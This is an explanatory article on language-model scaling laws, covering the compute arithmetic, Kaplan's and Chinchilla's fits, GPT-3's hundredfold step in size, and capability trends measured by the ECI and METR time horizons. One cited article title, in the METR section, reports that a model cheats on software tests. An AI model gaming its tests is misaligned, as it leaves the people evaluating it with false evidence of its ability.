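# Training a Model Far Larger Than Its Predecessor: Scaling Laws, Costs and Capability Timing

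## Parameters, training compute and the cost of running a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. How well it predicts depends mostly on its size and on the amount of text and computation used to train it. AI companies have raised all three from one generation of models to the next, usually in moderate steps and occasionally in a very large one. Suppose a developer makes its next model ten times the size of its current one when it could have made it twice the size. It will pay more to train the model and more every time somebody uses it. What does it gain in return, and do capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would have?

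A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which converted to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 14 percent. Companies seldom publish the loss of their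 commercial models, but Zvi reports in his December 2026 newsletter *AI #197* that OpenAI has released the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress.

Post-training then shapes the model for tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Running the finished model is called inference.

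### What training and running cost in arithmetic

Two approximations give the computation for both:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Compute to process one token at inference ≈ 2 × N

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Both formulas go back to Kaplan and colleagues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factors. As a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change with each parameter and with each intermediate result. Each of those two calculations takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so together they add another 4N. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still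 uses this convention, counting 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward.

Both formulas leave out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones in the model's context. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula that includes it. In a model of standard proportions, the ratio of the attention term to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). At a width of 10,000, attention adds less than 1 percent to the compute for the 1,024-token contexts they used, and doubles the compute at 120,000 tokens. The 2N estimate is therefore too low for very long documents, unless the developer uses a form of attention that needs less compute.

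These two formulas count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so it has far fewer active parameters than total parameters. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B gives both counts: 235 billion total and 22 billion active, a sparsity of about 11x. The model needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 22 billion parameters, though its operator must still keep all 235 billion in memory. A developer can therefore increase the total tenfold while the compute given by the formulas stays almost the same, so estimating the cost of a model described as "ten times larger" requires knowing which count grew.

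### Three models

Model A has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Model B has ten times as many parameters and is trained on the same data. Model C has ten times as many parameters as Model A and is trained on ten times as many tokens.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
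| Training compute (6ND) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compute per token run (2N) | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 2 × 10¹² FLOP | 2 × 10¹² FLOP |
| Tokens run before inference compute equals training compute (3D) | 6 trillion | 6 trillion | 60 trillion |

The developer chose not to train a model twice the size of its predecessor, which would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same data. Model B takes 5 times that much compute, and model C takes 50 times that much.

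B and C each cost ten times as much per token to run as A, even though C's training took ten times the compute of B's. The developer pays for extra data once. It pays for extra parameters in training and then again with every token the model processes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, describes this as training once and deploying many copies. How soon the running cost overtakes the training cost depends on use. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would spend 2 × 10²³ FLOP daily on model A and 2 × 10²⁴ on model B, and in either case it would match the compute of the original pretraining within six days. (In money the comparison also depends on memory, which limits how efficiently an operator can serve a large model.)

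Post-training compute also grows with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts reinforcement learning as a forward pass to generate each attempt, another through a fixed reference copy of the model, and a training pass over the result. Together these take 10N FLOP per token. A trillion tokens of attempts would require 10²⁴ FLOP for model A, nearly as much as its pretraining, and ten times that for model B. With a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning, the developer can therefore train B on only a tenth as many tokens of attempts as A.

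Developers can also shift cost between training and running a model without changing its performance. Epoch AI lists overtraining (training a smaller model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute) and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) among the methods that raise training costs and lower running costs. Letting a model reason at length before it answers lowers training costs and raises running costs. Epoch roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in one cost can offset a tenfold decrease in the other, though the estimate is substantially uncertain and applies only over a few orders of magnitude. The developer in the example could therefore keep model A and let it reason for longer, instead of choosing the twofold model.

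### Logarithms and trends

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the gains from scale as a power law. Every tenfold increase in parameters, data or compute multiplies the excess loss by the same factor, where excess loss is the loss above a floor that scale cannot remove. Researchers plot gains against the logarithm of size because the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Going from 100 to 200 billion parameters covers the same distance on such a chart as going from 1 to 2 trillion.

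In the early fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95 as long as data was plentiful. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it multiplies the loss by 0.84. By this fit, a tenfold increase takes five times the compute of a twofold one and cuts the loss by 16 percent instead of 5, about three times the gain. Its result is also harder to predict, because Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty in a forecast widens with logarithmic distance from the largest model in the fit, and that distance is over three times as large for a tenfold step as for a twofold one.

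Training compute grows by a fairly steady ratio. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a hundredfold increase about 34. Suppose model A was on the trend and model B follows six months later with ten times the compute. The trend would by then have reached 2.2 times A's compute, so B would be 4.5 times above it, and the trend would take another 11 months to catch up. A model that is "ahead of trend" has such a gap, which can be measured either as a multiple of the trend's compute or as the time the trend needs to catch up.

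Model B is 11 months ahead in compute but probably less than 11 months ahead in capability, because developers also improve their methods over time. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by those improvements, therefore grows faster than compute alone. A rival that reaches B's compute 11 months later will use better methods than those used to train B.

The progress of later models matters as much as the size of the gap. They may improve at the old pace from the new level (a level shift), improve faster than before (a slope change), or gradually return to the old trend. In that last case, the developer only got an expected gain early.

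### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring how far ahead a model is in capability requires a scale that covers several years of models. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Not every model is tested on every benchmark, so Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models tested on more than one, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that benchmark scores correlate highly, which makes a single number workable.

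The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The index can overrate a model tuned to its benchmarks and underrate a specialized one, and old scores shift a little when Epoch refits the index with new data. The choice of tests also affects the measured trend. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of capability but not in a fourth, which came from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools.

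According to Epoch AI, the industry's highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Each company also has its own trend, and a model can be ahead of its company's trend but not the industry's, or the reverse.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, scored above Anthropic's own trend but slightly below the industry's. Its ECI is 162.5. A straight line from Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0, November 2025) to Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7, May 2026) rises about 15 points a year and reaches 158.2 by June 9. By this crude measure, based on only two models, Fable 5 was four points, or a little over three months, ahead of Anthropic's trend. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, and a line from that score at the industry's pace reaches 163.5 by June 9, a point above Fable 5. The 90 percent interval on Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a lead of less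 than about three months would be hard to detect. A company that trails its rivals can release a large model that scores well above its own trend without speeding up the industry's progress.

Anthropic also computes its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its values are not comparable with Epoch's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied on it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This estimate covers only Anthropic's models, so it can hold while the industry's trend stays at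 14 points a year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon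 measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended.

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent progress looks faster still. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four months reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

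Time-horizon estimates for a single model are very imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and says it is confident mainly in the slope of the long-run trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that range covers about 15 months of progress, which is more than model B's lead in the example. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

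METR's tasks are also too short to measure the strongest models reliably. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports on a revised set of tests. Newsroom America describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

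METR's time horizons may not carry over to other kinds of work. Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate AI's ability to handle research tasks in practice. He points to OpenAI's internal work, where the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. This record covers only five months at one company, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less.

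## 2020 and 2021: the first scaling laws and the hundredfold step to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which the company presented in May 2020, had 175 billion, or 117 times as many. Four months earlier, Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI had measured how loss falls as models, datasets and compute grow, and published formulas for predicting the gain from such an increase. All ten also worked on GPT-3.

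### The measurements

The team trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Model size ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a two-millionfold range, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. (The sizes leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.) When only one quantity held a model back, the loss L followed a power law in that quantity:

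- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- Training tokens: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- Compute, divided in the best way between size and data: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model's ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

Applied to a model of GPT-2's size with plenty of data, the first formula gives these values:

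| Parameters | Size relative to GPT-2 | Predicted loss | Fall in loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1x | 2.30 | – | 10% |
| 3 billion | 2x | 2.19 | 5% | 11% |
| 15 billion | 10x | 1.93 | 16% | 14% |
| 150 billion | 100x | 1.62 | 30% | 20% |

A hundredfold increase gains about six times as much as a doubling does.

Only the first row lies within the range that the team had tested. The formulas also let the loss fall toward zero, but it must level off above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own laws conflict at around 10¹² parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also warned that they had no solid theory to explain the laws, so they could not say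 when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

### Why the advice favored size

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents in their scaling laws, which imply that ten times the data cuts the loss by 20 percent and ten times the parameters cuts it by 16 percent.

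The explanation lies in how the loss falls during a single training run. The team described it as a sum of two parts:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates during training, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The first part comes from the model's limited size and the second from unfinished training. Making ten times as many updates removes 83 percent of the second part, so it soon becomes small, and after that only a larger model can lower the loss much.

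The best use of a fixed amount of compute is therefore to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. The usual practice at the time was to train a smaller model until it had almost stopped improving. The team estimated that the large model reaches the same loss as the smaller one with 2.7 times the parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute.

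The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times the tokens. A model 100 times larger would need about 550 times the compute but only 5.5 times the tokens. Most of the extra tokens could go into larger batches, which many chips process at once, so the number of updates would hardly rise. A developer with enough chips could train a far larger model without waiting much longer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the split between model size and data in favor of more data.

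The advice was based only on training compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model makes sense when the compute used to run it is also counted. In their fit, a model at 60 percent of the best size needs 20 percent more training compute to reach the same loss, but would then use 40 percent less compute to process each token.

### GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested the laws at a larger scale. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the largest took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. It was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. This broadly followed Kaplan's advice, though Kaplan's formula for the best model size, extended to this much compute, gives an even larger model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one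 adjusts for batch size.

The loss kept falling along the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. GPT-3's parameter count and training compute were each within a factor of six of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail.

OpenAI then tested what the lower loss was worth on actual tasks. It gave each model either an instruction alone (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot) or as many examples as fit in the context, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). None of this changed the model's parameters. These are some of the few-shot scores, in percent:

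| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| SAT word analogies | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| ANLI round 1, whether one text implies another | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
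| Restoring words spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each column shows a model about ten times larger than the one before. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close to GPT-2 in size but was trained on the same data as GPT-3, so comparing it with GPT-3 isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does.

On SuperGLUE, each tenfold increase in model size added somewhat less than the last: 10 points, then 7, then 6. Addition improved much more abruptly. On two-digit problems, the 1.3-billion-parameter model almost always failed, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got every answer right. On three-digit problems, accuracy rose from under 10 percent with the 13-billion-parameter model to 80 percent with GPT-3. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17. Nobody could have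 predicted these jumps from the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

Larger models also made better use of examples. Between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, the SuperGLUE score rose by 9 points without examples and by 13 with them. The 1.3-billion-parameter model already scored 10 points higher with examples than without, so the ability to use them grew with size and did not first appear in GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), however, describes the ability to perform new tasks from few or no examples as mostly absent in GPT-2.

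People also found the largest model's writing harder to tell from human writing. OpenAI showed about 80 participants per model a mix of real and generated news articles of around 200 words. Participants correctly identified the smallest model's articles 76 percent of the time and GPT-3's 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Tasks that barely improved

Some abilities barely improved with size. No model could restore words spelled backwards. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance, and OpenAI tried several phrasings without success. On ANLI, every smaller model stayed at chance, about 33 percent. GPT-3 rose slightly above it in the first round and reached about 40 percent in the third, where the best specialized system scored 48.

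OpenAI suspected that some of these failures came from the design of the models. WiC and ANLI both require comparing two pieces of text, which may be harder for a model like GPT-3 that processes text only from left to right. Reversing a word is hard for a model whose input is split into tokens of several letters each. If OpenAI was right, training a larger model of the same design would be an expensive way to fix either problem.

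Other scores rose little because they had little room left to improve. On ReCoRD, a reading test where the best system scored 92.5 percent, the score rose from 88.9 percent at 13 billion parameters to 89.0 percent at 175 billion. The PIQA score rose only 2.4 points over the same step, and it is in some doubt because part of the test may have been in the training data. Because of a bug, OpenAI had not removed all the overlap between its training text and the tests, and retraining would have cost too much. Its checks suggested that the overlap had little effect on most of the test scores.

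GPT-3 also fell well short of the best specialized systems. On SuperGLUE's official test, it scored 71.8, while the best system scored 89.0. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0. Both of these other systems had been trained further on examples of the tasks. BERT-Large used 125,000 examples in total, while GPT-3 saw 32 per task in its prompt. GPT-3's advantage was that a user could give it a new task without training it again.

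This helps explain why people disagreed about the result. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. He had drawn the opposite conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he wrote that the huge increase in size had not run into diminishing returns, to the surprise of most observers, himself included. In one sense the returns did diminish, since a power law requires ever more parameters for the same fall in loss. But the trend did not break, and a break would have made a still larger model a bad bet.

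The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that larger models would be useful but predicts that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. It expects them to stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. The arithmetic results are some evidence against this prediction. Later models reason far better, but much of that improvement came from post-training, so it does not show what size alone would have achieved.

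### How far ahead of the trend GPT-3 was

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, but about 10 times the size of the largest dense model in the industry. Other companies had already trained models with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG reached 17 billion in February 2020. The record had risen about elevenfold in the year since GPT-2. At that pace, a model with 175 billion parameters would have appeared around the start of 2021, so by this rough measure GPT-3 came about eight months early.

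The record parameter count then rose much more slowly. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022. PaLM was three times GPT-3's size after nearly two years, and Kaplan's formula predicts only an 8 percent lower loss from that increase. Another hundredfold step would have meant 17.5 trillion parameters. The industry reached a large parameter count early and then slowed down, so GPT-3 neither started a period of faster growth nor shifted the old trend upward.

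GPT-3's training compute was far below the trend for the largest AI systems of all kinds. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The largest of those runs produced AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and took roughly 2,000 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate. If the doubling had continued at that rate, the record would have grown about 550-fold between AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and GPT-3's in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

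The 3.4-month figure depended heavily on a few exceptional systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on more systems and found a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s. They also found that, from late 2015, companies trained a separate group of large models with 10 to 100 times more compute than other models. GPT-3 was well ahead of its time among language models, but a few companies had already been willing to pay for that much compute in other fields.

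### What a burst of spending can and cannot do

Forecasters had worried about the cost of this growth before GPT-3 existed. OpenAI noted that compute had grown 300,000-fold over a period in which doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have given a sevenfold increase. Much of the difference came from using more chips for longer, which raised the cost. In a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

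If the largest training run costs $10 million, the compute for such runs doubles every 3.4 months and the price of a FLOP halves every two years, then spending on the largest run must grow about eightfold a year. After five years, a single run would cost more than $350 billion.

*On AI and Compute* reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel drew pessimistic conclusions because the trend would soon have to stop. In response, it raises the possibility that AI systems will pass the computing power of the human brain before then. A burst of spending that cannot last can still matter a great deal if it pays for enough compute to reach an important capability. Forecasters disagree about how much compute such a capability needs, and the growth rate alone cannot settle the disagreement.

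Gwern's essay gave a reason to think that the burst could continue, describing GPT-3's scale as trivial by global standards. GPT-3 had cost what a well-funded research group could afford, and others could have paid for a similar model but had chosen not to. If larger models kept improving and money was not yet the limit, a company could get the next gain early by deciding to pay for it. Once companies spend all they can easily afford, however, the next hundredfold increase needs a different kind of budget.

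Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, put spending into a formal forecast in 2020. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimates when transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) might arrive. As Epoch AI explains in its summary, the report treats compute as the main bottleneck. It uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute training such a system would take, and then asks when somebody could afford that much. The answer depends on three things that change over time:

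- how much a developer is willing to spend on one training run
- how much compute a dollar buys
- how far better algorithms reduce the compute required

The product of these three factors is the effective compute of the largest run. A developer can raise the first factor a hundredfold by signing a contract. The other two keep improving through years of work by chipmakers and researchers, whether or not anyone trains an unusually large model.

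The time gained by a burst of spending depends on how fast those other two factors improve. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the compute needed to match a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved about every 17 months. If the price of compute also halves every two years, effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year at constant spending. A developer that raises its spending from $10 million to $1 billion then reaches a given level of effective compute about five and a half years earlier than on the old budget.

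A hundredfold increase in spending gains a developer less time when methods improve faster. OpenAI found that machine translation needed 61 times less compute after three years, which is about a fourfold improvement each year. At that pace, the increase puts the developer less than three years ahead, because it could have reached the same level in that time on the old budget.

The developer cannot keep increasing its spending a hundredfold for long. A second such increase would raise the cost of one run from $1 billion to $100 billion, and a third would raise it to $10 trillion, about half of US GDP in 2020. Once spending stops rising, effective compute again grows only as fast as hardware and algorithms improve, though from a higher level. The developer stays ahead of its old path only while it keeps spending the higher amount. If it would have reached that level of spending a few years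 later anyway, the early increase brings forward only the capabilities that arrive before then.

Separating the factors also makes it easier to see later where a forecast went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. The analysis lists the length of training runs as a further factor, since a company can get more compute by training a model on the same chips for longer. That has a limit too, because every extra month delays the model's release. A forecaster who extrapolates from years when budgets were growing and training runs were getting longer will expect later capabilities too early, unless progress in hardware or algorithms speeds up enough to compensate.

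## 2022 and 2023: larger models need more data, and lower loss is not the same as ability

Between 2020 and early 2022, companies made their largest language models bigger without training them on more text. GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher each processed 270 to 300 billion tokens in training, roughly as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) argued that this approach used compute poorly, and that these models should have been much smaller and trained for much longer.

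### Three ways to find the best split

The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D), and it estimated the answer with three methods:

- Vary the length of training. The team trained each model size four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it then looked up which size had reached the lowest loss.
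- Vary the size at fixed compute. For nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes until the budget ran out. Plotted against size, the final losses form a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones stop too early. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
- Fit one formula to all the final losses.

The formula is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

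E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, a floor that Kaplan's formulas lacked. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 by the first method, 0.49 by the second and 0.46 by the third. Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73.

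### Why ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute

The square root follows from the formula. Training compute is 6ND, so with fixed compute, a model that is 1 percent larger must train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the second term by α percent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the third term by β percent of its value. At the best split these two effects cancel:

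α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β

Replacing D with compute/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = (αa/βb)^(1/(α+β)) × (compute/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best D grows as compute to the power α/(α+β). The two exponents add up to 1, so if α and β are equal, each is one half, and the best size and the best number of tokens both grow as the square root of compute. A model with ten times the parameters then needs ten times the tokens, and therefore a hundred times the compute.

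With Kaplan's exponent, ten times the parameters needed only 23 times the compute. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a developer on that trend reaches 23 times its current compute in about two years and 100 times in almost three. A developer that wants a model ten times larger sooner must either pay for far more compute than the trend predicts or train the model on too little text.

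### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann's team tested its conclusion by training a model with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Using three methods, the team had estimated that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and almost five times its training tokens.

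| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall (five examples) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| TruthfulQA, resisting common misconceptions (no examples) | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on three of four common-sense tests. It needs about a quarter of Gopher's compute for each token it processes.

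Some of the gain may have other causes. Hoffmann's team used a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Training on almost five times as much text also makes it more likely that the training data included test material. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast 15 months early because of a better method. It was smaller than its predecessor, Gopher, and used about as much training compute.

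### Why Kaplan's answer was different

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and estimated the loss of a shorter run from the loss partway through a longer one. At that point the learning rate is still too high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues give this as one reason why Kaplan's team favored size over data. *Agentic Large Language Models* also says that using losses from early in training biased the result toward large models with short runs.

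The models in Kaplan's study were also smaller, many of them below 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. This made it matter more that Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which are a large share of a small model. Leaving them out makes the smallest models look even smaller, so loss appears to fall more slowly as size grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports Pearce and Song's 2024 finding that counting these parameters raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. If β is also 0.366, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 with the lower α, matching Kaplan's result, and 0.50 with the higher one, matching Hoffmann's.

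### The corrected formula

Hoffmann's third method contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original coefficients fit these points poorly and implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported error margins were also so narrow that achieving them would have required around 600,000 training runs.

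Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Its fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them up, which made the program stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding in the published coefficients made matters worse. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two methods. The best parameter count N grows as compute to the power 0.51, so ten times the parameters needs 89 times the compute, close to the round figure of 100.

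### The loss of models A, B and C

Model A has exactly 20 tokens per parameter. The refit gives these losses for A, B and C, with two alternatives for comparison:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| Twice A's size, same data | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.057 | 0.066 | 1.940 |
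| Model B | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.032 | 0.066 | 1.916 |
| Best split of B's compute | 340 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.047 | 0.045 | 1.909 |
| Model C | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

C's loss is 0.077 lower than A's, and B's is 0.040 lower, so about half of the gain from a tenfold increase is lost when only the parameters grow (60 percent with Hoffmann's original coefficients). Extra size can't make up for this, because even an infinitely large model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.883, slightly above C's.

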